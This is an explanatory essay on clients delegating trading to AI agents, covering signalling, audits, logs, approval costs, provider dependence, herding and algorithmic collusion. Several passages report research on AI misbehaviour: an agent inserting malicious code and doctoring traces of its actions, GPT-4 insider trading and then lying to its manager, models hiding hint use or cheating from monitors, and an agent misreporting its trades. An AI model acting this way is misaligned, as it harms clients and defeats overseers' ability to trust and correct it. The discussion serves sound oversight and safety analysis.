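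An accurate number can be just as misleading. In 2023 the SEC charged Titan, an adviser with a popular app, over an advertisement for a crypto strategy with "annualized" returns of 2,700%. Titan had taken a hypothetical three-week result and assumed the strategy would repeat it all year. A gain of about 21% every three weeks compounds to roughly that figure. By the same method, Qwen's winning return in Alpha Arena comes to more than 7,000% a year.

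### Signals that cost more to fake

Any provider can write "AI-powered" on its website, so the label doesn't help clients tell good providers from bad ones. Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a signal separates good from bad only if it is harder or more expensive for the bad ones to send.

A warranty can do this. In the lemons example, suppose a good system has a 2% chance each year of a serious fault, such as trading outside its mandate, and a bad one has a 40% chance. A provider promises to pay the client $250 if such a fault occurs. The promise costs the good provider an average of $5 a year and the bad one $100. If clients pay $100 for a system with the warranty, the good provider earns $25 after its costs, while the bad one would lose $10, so it won't offer the warranty. Clients can then take the warranty as a sign of a good system, even if they know nothing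 about the software.

A promise to pay for faults can distinguish a good system from a bad one because faults are much more common in the bad system. Annual returns differ too little for a similar promise to work. With a tracking error of 10%, a system that beats its benchmark by an average of one percentage point a year still trails it in 46% of years, while a system that lags by an average of one point trails it in 54%. A promise to pay $250 for every year behind the benchmark would therefore cost the two providers an average of $115 and $135 a year. Neither could afford it at a price of $100.

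Fees tied to results have the same weakness and a new one. Suppose a provider receives 20% of any annual return above the benchmark, and nothing if the return falls short.

| Provider | Tracking error | Average fee, as share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 10% | 0.80% |
| Beats the benchmark by one point | 10% | 0.90% |
| No skill | 20% | 1.60% |

Skill adds a tenth of a point to the fee, while doubling the risk doubles the fee. If the provider also had to pay 20% of any shortfall, as under the linear contract for hidden effort, a provider without skill would earn nothing on average, however much risk it took. Few providers would accept those terms from small clients, even where the law allowed them.

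Dean Foster and Peyton Young argue in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010) that it is very hard to design a fee that attracts skilled managers and keeps out unskilled ones, because unskilled managers can imitate a good record. Suppose a manager makes a bet each year that gains 11.1% nine times out of ten and otherwise loses everything. The bet earns nothing on average, but $0.9^5\approx59\%$ of such managers will have five straight years of 11% gains, with no sign of volatility. A trading agent that sells options against rare crashes could build up a similar record without anyone intending it.

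Audits avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on returns. An auditor could have found out in days whether Delphia's algorithm existed. The voluntary Global Investment Performance Standards already require firms that adopt them to report all comparable accounts together, which stops a firm from showing only its best one. For a language-model system, an auditor could also count the versions the provider tried, and confirm which model ran, when its training data ended and which costs the results include. These checks cover much of what Xu and colleagues found missing from the research.

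An audit cannot certify that a system will beat the market, and it describes the system only as it was on a certain date. Once the provider switches to a newer model, the client has a different system, and what she learned from the old one's returns may no longer apply.

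## Monitoring what a system does

An audit describes a trading system on one date, but a log can cover everything the system does afterwards. A human fund manager leaves a record of the orders he placed, but not of which reports he read or how long he thought about them. Software can record every price it receives, every document it opens and every order it sends.

In theory, automation should therefore end hidden action. In the earlier example, the surplus was one sixth when the principal couldn't observe effort and one half when she could, because she could then ask for the effort she wanted and pay for it. A client with a log seems to be in that better position, but only if the log is complete, somebody reads it, and the reasons it records actually produced the trades.

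Brunnermeier points out that engineers can often record a neural network's inputs, its output and the calculations in between without being able to explain why it produced that output. A log might show that an agent opened a news story about ROAR at 10:02 and sold 40 shares at 10:04, but not whether the story led to the sale.

### Gaps in the record

When a client connects an outside agent to her brokerage account, no single company has the whole record. The AI platform has her instruction and the model's text, the data vendor has the searches, and the broker has the requests and orders that reached its server. If the agent sells after reading a false rumour on a forum, the broker sees only a price check and a sale. A broker that hosts the agent can keep more of the record in one place.

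An agent may also be able to alter the record. Brunnermeier describes a test, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026, in which agents had internet access and ran without their developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions, 19 in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved worst. It tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and changed the traces of its earlier actions to make them look innocent. Agents with safeguards would probably do this less often, so these rates can't be applied to brokerage accounts. Whatever the rate, keeping the log where the agent can't write to it is an easy remedy. A broker's order records meet that condition, but a file on the laptop where a client runs her agent may not.

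### Records that nobody reads

In September 2026, agents used Robinhood's tools about 200 times per account per day. A client who spent five seconds on each entry would need 17 minutes a day to skim the log, and most entries would probably be price checks.

Firms can afford to read more of their logs, but they don't always act on the warnings they receive. Knight Capital's staff received 97 automated emails pointing to a fault on the morning in 2012 when its software lost over $400 million. Firms also have the same reason to neglect logs as to neglect testing, because reading them costs money and clients can't tell whether anyone does it. Logs can show what the software did, but the firm's monitoring effort then becomes the hidden action that clients can't observe.

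### An insider tip

A log of reasons would be more useful than a log of orders if the reasons were reliable, but they may not be. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, showed this in their 2023 paper *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*. The paper describes a simulated firm where GPT-4 managed a portfolio and could read messages, look up market data and place trades.

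The researchers put it under pressure in three ways. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed much better results next quarter, its search for promising low-risk trades failed, and a colleague forecast a weak market. Then a trader at the firm told it about an unannounced merger. The manager had already told it that the company did not accept insider trading.

GPT-4 traded on the tip in roughly three quarters of runs. It then had to report to the manager, and about nine times out of ten it gave some other reason for the trade, such as market trends. When the manager asked whether it had known about the merger in advance, it usually denied it, again about nine times out of ten. It therefore traded, hid the reason and denied it in about

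$$0.75\times0.9\times0.9\approx60\%$$

of all runs. The model also had a private space for reasoning, where it often mentioned the tip and the need to keep it from the manager. Someone who read that text could have caught many of the false reports.

With less pressure, GPT-4 used the tip much less often, but still did sometimes. A general instruction not to break the law also reduced the trading considerably, but only a strong and specific ban on insider trading stopped it. The model also traded on the tip less when the messages implied a higher risk of getting caught. A warning in the prompt can evidently influence a model that can't be fined, though this wasn't deterrence in the ordinary sense because GPT-4 had nothing to lose.

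The researchers designed the scenario to produce this behaviour, with the tip arriving just when the model was under pressure and had found nothing else to buy. They presented the result as proof that such deception can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does, so we can infer little about real trading desks from the 75% figure. The comparisons between versions of the scenario are more reliable because only one thing changed at a time. The conditions are also not unusual, since human traders face bad quarters and receive tips too.

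GPT-4 is also long out of date, and nobody appears to have published a full rerun on the models that brokers offered in late 2026. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reused the scene to test a simple classifier that detects deception from the internal activity of Llama 3.3, a Meta model. With the threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the classifier caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still considered it too weak to be a robust defence. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a client or broker using a commercial model normally doesn't have.

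### What newer models leave out of their answers

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning, often called thinking, before they answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the thinking and answers of 12 open models. The models received 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. Some hints cited a professor who favoured the wrong answer, while others offered leaked or unauthorised information. Young searched the thinking and answers for words referring to the hint in the 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer it suggested.

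| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The hints closest to the insider tip are those involving leaked or unauthorised information, and their "thinking only" share was 62.7%. The share was 38.7% for hints from a professor, and most of those answers mentioned the professor. It was highest, at 72.2%, for hints that referred to an earlier answer. Those hints are not improper, so the results don't show that the models hide whatever looks improper.

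Omitting a hint also differs from denying it, and a short answer to a multiple-choice question has little room for a list of influences. Young suspects the omissions are a side effect of training that rewards only the final answer, not an intention to deceive. Searching for keywords is crude, since words such as "pattern" or "source" can appear in long reasoning for reasons unrelated to the hint.

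*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion study, used language models to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. An earlier study had found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate, but in the keyword study it mentioned the hint in its thinking and not in its answer 92.5% of the time. A supervisor who can read this model's thinking would learn about most of the hints, while a client who reads only its answers would learn about very few.

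Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. Young cites a finding that when models learned to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A system trained on trading profits might learn a shortcut that never appears in its explanations, though neither of Young's studies involved trading.

### Checking a reason against the log

A log of an agent's data requests lets the client test some of the agent's stated reasons for a trade. If the agent says it bought a company because of its low debt but never requested a balance sheet, the client has good reason to doubt it. *AlphaQuanter* (2025) reports a check of this kind on 50 sampled inputs. Three raters scored whether a trading system's requests matched the information it said it needed, and whether the results of those requests supported its claims. A single agent trained by reinforcement learning scored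 best, and a group of debating agents scored worst at matching its requests to its stated needs. The best-scoring agent was the researchers' own system, so independent replication would be useful.

An agent's report of what it did can also be wrong. *AStockArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents trading Chinese shares, gives the example of an agent that reports buying a million shares after ordering only 100,000. The benchmark compares agents' reports with the execution records and the changes in the account, and checks their stated reasons against the information they had at the time. Its records cover 3,198 decisions by 13 agents. A broker could automatically compare an agent's reports with the account, because this doesn't require understanding how the model thinks.

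An agent's stated reasons may pass these checks and still not be the ones that affected its decisions. Yu and colleagues had a second model label whether trading agents' daily reasoning referred to their holdings, past prices or news, which shows what the agents wrote about. In a separate test, the researchers slowed updates to the agents' portfolios, and longer delays hurt results more. This is better evidence that the decisions depended on current information, because it doesn't rely on the agents' explanations.

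### Approving 5 orders a day, or 500

Approval puts a person between the decision and the trade. Checking an order is worthwhile if

$$pdL>wt$$

where $p$ is the chance that the order is bad, $d$ the chance that the reviewer notices, $L$ the loss from a bad order, $t$ the minutes a check takes and $w$ the value of a minute.

Suppose 1% of orders are bad, a two-minute check catches 70% of those, and the client values her time at $15 an hour. Each check costs her 50 cents, so it pays only if a bad order loses more than about $71. In the table, she trades the same total amount in both cases, so each of the 500 orders is a hundredth the size of an order in the other case.

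| | 5 orders a day | 500 orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one bad order | $100 | $1 |
| Expected daily loss without checks | $5 | $5 |
| Time to check every order | 10 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Cost of that time | $2.50 | $250 |
| Loss prevented | $3.50 | $3.50 |

The American stock market's regular session lasts six and a half hours, which is too short for her to approve 500 orders carefully. Glancing at each order for five seconds would take 42 minutes of her time, worth about $10. That would cost more than it saved, even if her glances caught as many bad orders as careful checks.

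The 70% comes from research on how people search for rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Reviewing orders is a different task, but a client who has approved 99 sensible orders in a row probably looks less carefully at the next one.

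People also rely too much on automated help. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied student volunteers in a simulated flight task. Volunteers without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of events, while those with one responded correctly to only 59% of the events the aid missed, even though their instruments showed those events. A client with money at stake might be more careful at first.

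Many users of AI agents stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) that new users of its coding tool let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were still paying attention. Interrupting works less well for trading, because a client can't take back a completed trade the way a programmer can undo a change to code.

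Brunnermeier discusses requiring approval only above a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the system acts unchecked when it matters most, and if it is too low, people start to approve everything. He adds that someone who can't understand an action approves it blindly and so takes on liability without gaining control. This is too pessimistic for many orders, because a client who sees "sell all your bonds" can refuse if she needs the bonds, even without understanding the reason for the sale. The threshold should apply to the day's total as well as to single orders, because a system can split one large trade into hundreds of small ones.

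### Alerts, limits and a second model

The other forms of oversight cost less time per order, but each misses something that approval might catch.

| Oversight | Main cost | Catches best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each order | Time and delay | Single orders that are clearly wrong | Slow patterns, and errors that look normal |
| Alerts and samples afterwards | Time to investigate | Repeated faults | Fast losses |
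| Fixed limits | Good trades that exceed them | Large losses, even from unforeseen causes | Bad trades within the limits |
| Second model as reviewer | A fee per order, and false alarms | Orders that conflict with the mandate or the evidence | Errors that both models make |

Checking a sample is often the best use of a client's time. If she examines 10 of her 500 orders each day, she has a 77% chance of catching at least one bad order in a month of 21 trading days. The checks take seven hours of her time, worth $105, and the bad orders cost her the same amount that month. The sample pays for itself if she can end the fault once she catches it, and if the fault would otherwise have continued for another two months. Limits are a better protection than sampling against a fault that empties the account in an afternoon.

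A client needs to cap an agent's daily turnover as well as the size of each order. Suppose she has $50,000 and limits each order to $2,500. An agent that makes 250 purchases and 250 sales of that size in a day trades $1.25 million. At the costs Schwarz and colleagues measured, between 0.07% and 0.46% for a purchase and sale, she loses between $437 and $2,875 that day, even though every order is within her limit.

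An emergency stop is also a limit, but it can do harm if it comes halfway through a strategy. Brunnermeier warns that shutting off AI trading across a market could interrupt hedges and trigger demands for more collateral. In a single account, if an agent has bought a volatile share and is about to buy options that protect against a fall, disconnecting the agent leaves the client with the share and no protection. The client should decide in advance whether "stop" means making no new trades or also closing the open positions.

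A second model can read every order, which a person can't. Suppose it flags 80% of bad orders and 2% of good ones. Out of 500 orders, it flags 4 of the 5 bad ones and about 10 good ones, so the client has about 14 orders to check instead of 500. More than a quarter of those are bad, which should also make her more attentive. The checks take her 28 minutes, worth $7, and save her at most $4, so they still aren't worth her time. A firm whose orders are a hundred times larger could save up to $400 with the same half hour.

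The reviewer works much less well if it shares the trader's mistakes. Suppose half of the bad orders come from something that misleads both models, such as a forged press release. The reviewer misses all of these and 20% of the rest, so it misses

$$0.5+0.5\times0.2=60\%$$

of bad orders instead of 20%. Using another developer's model may help, and so may giving the reviewer a different source of news.

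Monitoring also depends on what the reviewer can read. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), had GPT-4o check a stronger model for cheating on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. When they trained the stronger model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. A provider that wants to monitor its system's reasoning should therefore be wary of training the system to make that reasoning look good.

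### What FINRA asks of brokers

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, was the first edition to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA (2025) lists seven of these risks. Five are familiar by now, including acting without human approval and pursuing badly designed rewards. The other two are that an agent may store, disclose or misuse sensitive data, and that it can have the general faults of generative AI, such as bias and invented facts.

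The report suggests that brokers consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put human oversight, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it mentions keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version ran and when, and checking outputs regularly for errors. The version record is particularly useful when a provider switches models. But the report doesn't mention keeping the model's thinking, and in Young's tests, most of the influence of the hints would not have shown up in logs of answers alone.

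FINRA offers these as suggestions and states that the report creates no new requirements. Its existing rules still apply to AI. One of them, Rule 3110, requires a broker to have a supervisory system suited to its business. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026), Greg Ruppert, who runs FINRA's regulatory operations, lists trade execution agents among the types of agent that brokers were beginning to explore. He notes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less transparent and predictable than normal supervision assumes.

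Both documents concern agents that brokers use themselves and give little guidance on a customer's own agent, which Robinhood says it doesn't monitor. The next edition may address this, but it had apparently not been published by 4 December 2026.

The SEC's examiners set out their 2027 priorities on 23 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*, they will assess whether firms' controls match what the firms told investors, and whether algorithms give advice that fits clients' profiles or stated strategies. An examiner can check much of this without knowing why a model made a particular trade. For example, if a firm has promised that a person reviews every order, the examiner can ask how many orders that person approved in a day and how long each review took.

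## Dependence on a system and on its provider

A client who finds a fault in a system can act on it only if she is able to stop using the system. Her dependence on the system is the harm that stopping would do her. Part of that harm is losing the service, which she would also lack if she had never delegated. The rest builds up because she delegated, as work comes to fit only one provider and people stop practising their skills.

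Dependence on a system differs from trust, which is a belief about how the system will behave. A client can trust a robo-adviser completely without depending on it much, if she could move her three index funds elsewhere in an afternoon. A fund whose last options specialist left years ago depends on its pricing program even if everyone there distrusts it.

### Raising the price after the client has settled in

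Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian explained in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978) how one side of a deal can exploit the other's commitment. In their example, a publisher rents a printing press for $5,500 a day, and the next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can demand a discount of almost $2,000 a day, because no one else would pay the owner more. Economists call this hold-up. Oliver Williamson described the same change in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Many firms may compete for a contract, but once it is awarded, the winner and the customer become hard for each other to replace.

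With rented AI models, the customer is usually the exposed side. Suppose an investment manager can rent equally good models from developers A and B for $200,000 a year. It picks A, then writes its instructions, tests and controls around A's model. Moving to B would now cost $150,000, and the manager expects to run the strategy for three more years. Ignoring interest, A can raise its price to

$$p_A=p_B+\frac{S}{T}=200{,}000+\frac{150{,}000}{3}=250{,}000$$

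before the manager gains by leaving. Here $S$ is the switching cost and $T$ the number of years left.

The extra $50,000 a year only moves money from one firm to another, but the fear of hold-up can also prevent useful work. Suppose the manager could spend $100,000 on tools that work only with A's model and would save it $180,000. If it expects A to take half the saving through higher prices, it would keep only $90,000, which is $10,000 less than the tools cost. So it doesn't build them, and the two firms together miss a net gain of $80,000.

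A long contract can fix the price, but the developer can still save money by lowering quality, which is harder to specify. Keeping a second model tested and ready may work better. If that costs the manager $15,000 a year and cuts the switching cost to $30,000, the developer can add at most $10,000 a year to its price instead of $50,000.

Klein and colleagues saw common ownership as another solution. Few brokers could train a leading model, but they can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own servers. Brunnermeier notes that Chinese open-weight models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in mid-2026, came close to the best proprietary models at a fraction of the cost. This limits how much any developer can charge, so a steep price rise is probably not the main danger for brokers now. Robinhood already offers models from two developers for its in-app agents.

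However, developers may gain an advantage from what customers tell them. Brunnermeier points out that an AI company receives a customer's private knowledge in the prompt, before the customer receives anything in return. A manager who explains a profitable strategy to a rented model may therefore be giving part of it away, unless the contract restricts what the developer can do with prompts.

### When the model changes or disappears

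A developer can also disrupt a strategy by changing the model while keeping its price the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 that were offered under the same name. The March version correctly judged whether a number was prime 84% of the time, and the June version 51%. Developers now commonly let business customers choose a dated version that stays fixed until the developer retires it.

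In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. After many users complained, it restored the model for paying users within days. Businesses that used GPT-4o through the API had access throughout. A retail client who runs an agent through a consumer app therefore has less protection than a firm with a contract, and is also less likely to have a second model ready.

When a provider withdraws a model, the replacement may be better in general but unsuitable for the manager's task. The manager has to test it from scratch while the old strategy's positions are still open. Like an emergency stop, a withdrawal can come halfway through a strategy, though exit orders already placed with the broker would still work because they don't need the model.

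If a few developers supply most financial firms, a fault in one developer's model, or its withdrawal, affects many firms at once. Brunnermeier wants central banks to test whether banks and market infrastructure could switch to a rival or an older version and keep critical functions running if a widely used model failed, was compromised or suddenly disappeared. He also wants regulators to keep switching costs low between developers and between versions.

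Such a test should cover which model each firm would switch to. If most firms name the same rival as their backup, a failure of the model they share would move them all to that rival on the same day.

### Taking the work back

A person can also be the backup if she can still do the work. Brunnermeier argues that people who depend on a system lose the knowledge they would need to do without it, as satellite navigation has weakened map reading. The navigation example is only an analogy, and the best evidence for such a loss comes from studies outside investing.

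The closest case to finance is an accounting firm that Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). Its staff had relied for years on software that handled the accounts for fixed assets, such as equipment. They remained responsible for the results, but their understanding of the task faded largely unnoticed until the firm stopped using the software. The case shows that professionals can sign off on figures they could no longer produce themselves, though one firm can't show how common this is.

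In a larger study from medicine, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only a few months before and after the change. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could account for part of the fall.

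Some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their control of the aircraft was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. A trader who takes over from a system would probably still know how to place an order, but might struggle to work out which positions belong together and which order to place first.

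Beginners may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code. Similarly, a junior analyst who lets a model write every trade proposal might learn least about spotting bad proposals, the part of the job that firms say people will keep.

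No comparable experiment on traders or portfolio managers seems to exist. Many retail clients had little trading skill to lose, but an agent can still make them dependent by putting them in positions they could not have built, and would not know how to close, by themselves. A firm can test its own dependence fairly cheaply by having staff run a small portfolio without the system for one week each quarter.

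### Many loyal agents, one trade

So far one client has depended on one system. When thousands do, loyal service to each can hurt them all.

Suppose 20,000 clients of the same system each own 50 shares of a small company, priced at $10. Bad news cuts the shares' true value to $9.70, and every client's agent decides to sell before the price falls. If only one client sold at $10, she would save $15. But together the agents sell a million shares, and every 100,000 shares sold push the price down 20 cents. The price falls to $8 before it recovers to $9.70, and the clients get $9 a share on average. Each client receives $450 for shares worth $485, so she would have been $35 better off doing nothing, and the buyers gain $700,000 in total.

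No agent was disloyal, and each one's decision would have been right for a client acting alone. A provider that saw all the orders could sell only 150,000 shares, stop when the price reached $9.70, and share the proceeds equally. Each client would then gain about $1. But when clients connect their own agents through different AI platforms to different brokers, no company sees all the orders.

The agents don't have to be identical for this to matter. Suppose $N$ agents each buy or sell an amount $q$ of the same share, with either choice equally likely, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. The typical size of their combined order is

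$$q\sqrt{N\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

If 10,000 agents each trade $1,000 and are equally likely to buy or sell, the standard deviation of their net order is $100,000 when they choose independently. It rises to about $3.2 million if the correlation between any two agents' choices is 0.1, and to $10 million if they all make the same choice.

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, reconstructed a simple share-trading strategy similar to those of many computer-driven hedge funds. That August, the strategy lost almost 7% in three days and regained almost 6% on the fourth. They suspected that one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, which moved prices against funds with similar positions and made them sell too. A fund that could wait recovered most of its losses, but one that had borrowed heavily might have had to sell before prices recovered.

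Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI trading agents could cause a "market meltdown" if they all responded to a signal in the same way, The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) reports. She was giving a speech, *Agents of change*, at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026. She also called it unrealistic to rely on a person to check every action an agent takes, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

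The Bank of England's Breeden had also argued in 2024 that traders who use the same models from a few providers could increasingly trade alike, according to Finadium's *BoE’s Breeden targets leveraged crowded trades for scrutiny as AI progresses*. The Bank is now running simulations to see whether herding by AI could deepen a selloff, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). It disclosed this while rejecting a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened.

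### How alike language models are

Nobody seems to have measured how often accounts run by the leading language models place the same trade at the same time. In Gong's model of markets, the danger depends on how similar the agents are, how closely their decisions are tied to execution and how few companies supply them, but his empirical work doesn't test these relationships.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed separately among three wrong options. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so spreading accounts across developers may add less variety than it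 seems to. Most models also favour technology companies and large companies.

On the other hand, trading agents with identical prompt templates have ended up thousands of dollars apart. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic herding experiments with language models and found the models less inclined than people to ignore their own information and follow earlier traders. That result is reassuring about copying, but thousands of agents could still read the same headline and separately reach the same conclusion, as in the example of the 20,000 clients.

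Brokers could measure this directly because they know which accounts agents run. They could check whether those accounts trade the same share in the same direction within a minute of each other more often than other customers' accounts do.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Agents that place similar orders hurt their own clients. Trading programs can also learn to benefit their owners at other investors' expense. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that learned to do this without communicating.

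In each round of their model, a few informed traders know what an asset is worth, while noise traders buy and sell it for reasons unrelated to its value. A third group, such as pension funds hedging a risk or private investors following price charts, buys more when the price is below its usual value and less when it is above. A market maker sees only the total of the informed and noise traders' orders, and sets a price that balances the cost of holding the asset against the risk of mispricing it. The asset then pays out, and the next round uses a new asset.

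A simplified example shows why informed traders would like to hold back. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth $1.20 more than its usual value, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent.

| What the two traders do | Shares each | Rise in price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 40 and 40 | $0.80 | $16 and $16 |
| Act as a cartel | 30 and 30 | $0.60 | $18 and $18 |
| One breaks ranks | 45 and 30 | $0.75 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

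Each does best by buying more while the other holds back, which normally makes such restraint hard to maintain.

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with programs that used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A program keeps a score for each trade size $x$ in each situation $s$. After a trade that earns $\pi$ and leads to situation $s'$, it updates the score:

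$$Q(s,x)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x)+\alpha\left[\pi+\rho\max_{x'}Q(s',x')\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the newest result, and $\rho$ is the value of future profit relative to current profit. The program usually chooses the size with the highest score but sometimes tries one at random, and it does this less often as it learns. It has no information about who else is trading.

They measured collusion by how far average profit $\pi^C$ rises from the competitive level $\pi^N$ towards the cartel level $\pi^M$:

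$$\Delta=\frac{\pi^C-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

A $\Delta$ of zero means full competition, and a $\Delta$ of one means a perfect cartel. In a market with little noise and many investors of the third kind, $\Delta$ averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The increase is similar in the example, where three quarters of the way from $16 to $18 is $17.50, or 9% more than $16.

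In that market the programs had learned to punish. They normally traded cautiously, but after the price moved unusually far, both traded aggressively for about two rounds, which cut their profits. The researchers tested this by adding unexpected orders to move the price. The programs didn't react to a tiny price shock, but they responded in about the same way to larger shocks of very different sizes. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' memory, collusion fell to zero.

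In noisy markets the programs colluded by mistake. When an aggressive trade lost a lot of money through bad luck, its score dropped and the program seldom tried it again, so the low score was never corrected. A lucky trade also got the wrong score, but the program kept using it until the score was right. Both programs therefore became too cautious, and each profited from the other's caution. When the researchers forced one to trade aggressively, the other didn't react. They call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and this one "artificial stupidity".

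Either way, prices reflected less of what the informed traders knew. In the example, the price covers two thirds of the $1.20 gap under competition and half under a cartel. The market also became less liquid, and the extra profit came from other investors. In the low-noise simulation, each program earned about 54 units, and the investors who ignored the news lost about 108.

The losses in Dou and colleagues' simulation would be just as large if the behavior were not called collusion. Aaron Brown objects to the word in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), arguing that there can be no secret agreement without an agreement. He has a point about the word, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the test under competition law is communication or shared intent.

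It is more doubtful that deployed systems would behave this way. The main experiments used two programs, each with 15 possible trade sizes and a memory of one round. Collusion decreased with more traders. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds for their behavior to stabilize. At one round a second during stock market hours, even 20 million would take more than three years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets first. That answers the objection about time, but a program trained alone wouldn't necessarily learn to cooperate with a rival firm's.

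All the programs also used the same algorithm and settings. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues argue that traders would avoid better algorithms because an arms race would destroy everyone's profits. This argument seems weak because the first firm to upgrade would gain at the others' expense, just like the trader who breaks ranks. Their stronger argument is that firms share suppliers, and those that build on the same underlying models may end up with similar programs without intending to.

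Language models may collude less than Q-learning programs. In a 2025 study by Anand and colleagues, which Brunnermeier cites, the language models coordinated less and behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. But Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent AI agents, some of them language models, learned to keep prices high when selling goods. They also cite field evidence from German petrol stations after pricing algorithms arrived in 2017. For now, the trading result is best read as a warning about programs that learn from their own profits, and is weak evidence about how a retail client's Claude or ChatGPT agent would behave.

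### A market that people can still run

To make collusion harder, Brunnermeier suggests that exchanges match orders in batches at random times and publish less detailed data, so that programs can't quickly detect and punish a rival that stops colluding. In the simulations, however, noisier prices ended collusion by punishment but, once the noise was strong enough, caused collusion by mistake. Publishing less detailed data might therefore replace one kind of collusion with the other. His proposal that regulators require a variety of algorithms would be less prone to this problem.

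His main proposal is to split the market into one venue for slow, simple orders and another for the fast trading that AI dominates. If AI trading failed, people could keep trading in the slower venue. That venue would also keep human traders in practice. However, the market would be less efficient on ordinary days because fewer buyers and sellers would meet in each venue.

Brunnermeier doubts that an off switch would be enough on its own. He accepts that exchanges' existing pauses after sharp falls have helped. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a five-second pause in trading was enough to stop the fall in the price of a major stock index future. But AI traders could learn to exploit the rule by rushing to sell before a pause, triggering one to shut out rivals, or taking positions for the reopening. Switching off AI trading entirely would be riskier still, because programs supply most of the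 market's liquidity and people couldn't replace it at short notice. The Bank of England is researching such kill switches, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). Brunnermeier thinks a switch would be more credible if a human venue already existed to take over essential trading.

That venue would need customers on ordinary days, when most investors would get better prices where the programs trade. Regulators might have to pay dealers to stay at the venue, or require some orders to go there. Keeping AI out would also be difficult, because a client can ask a language model what to buy and type in the order herself. A speed limit would be easier to enforce than a ban on AI, but 20,000 clients who had all followed the same advice could still sell at the same time.

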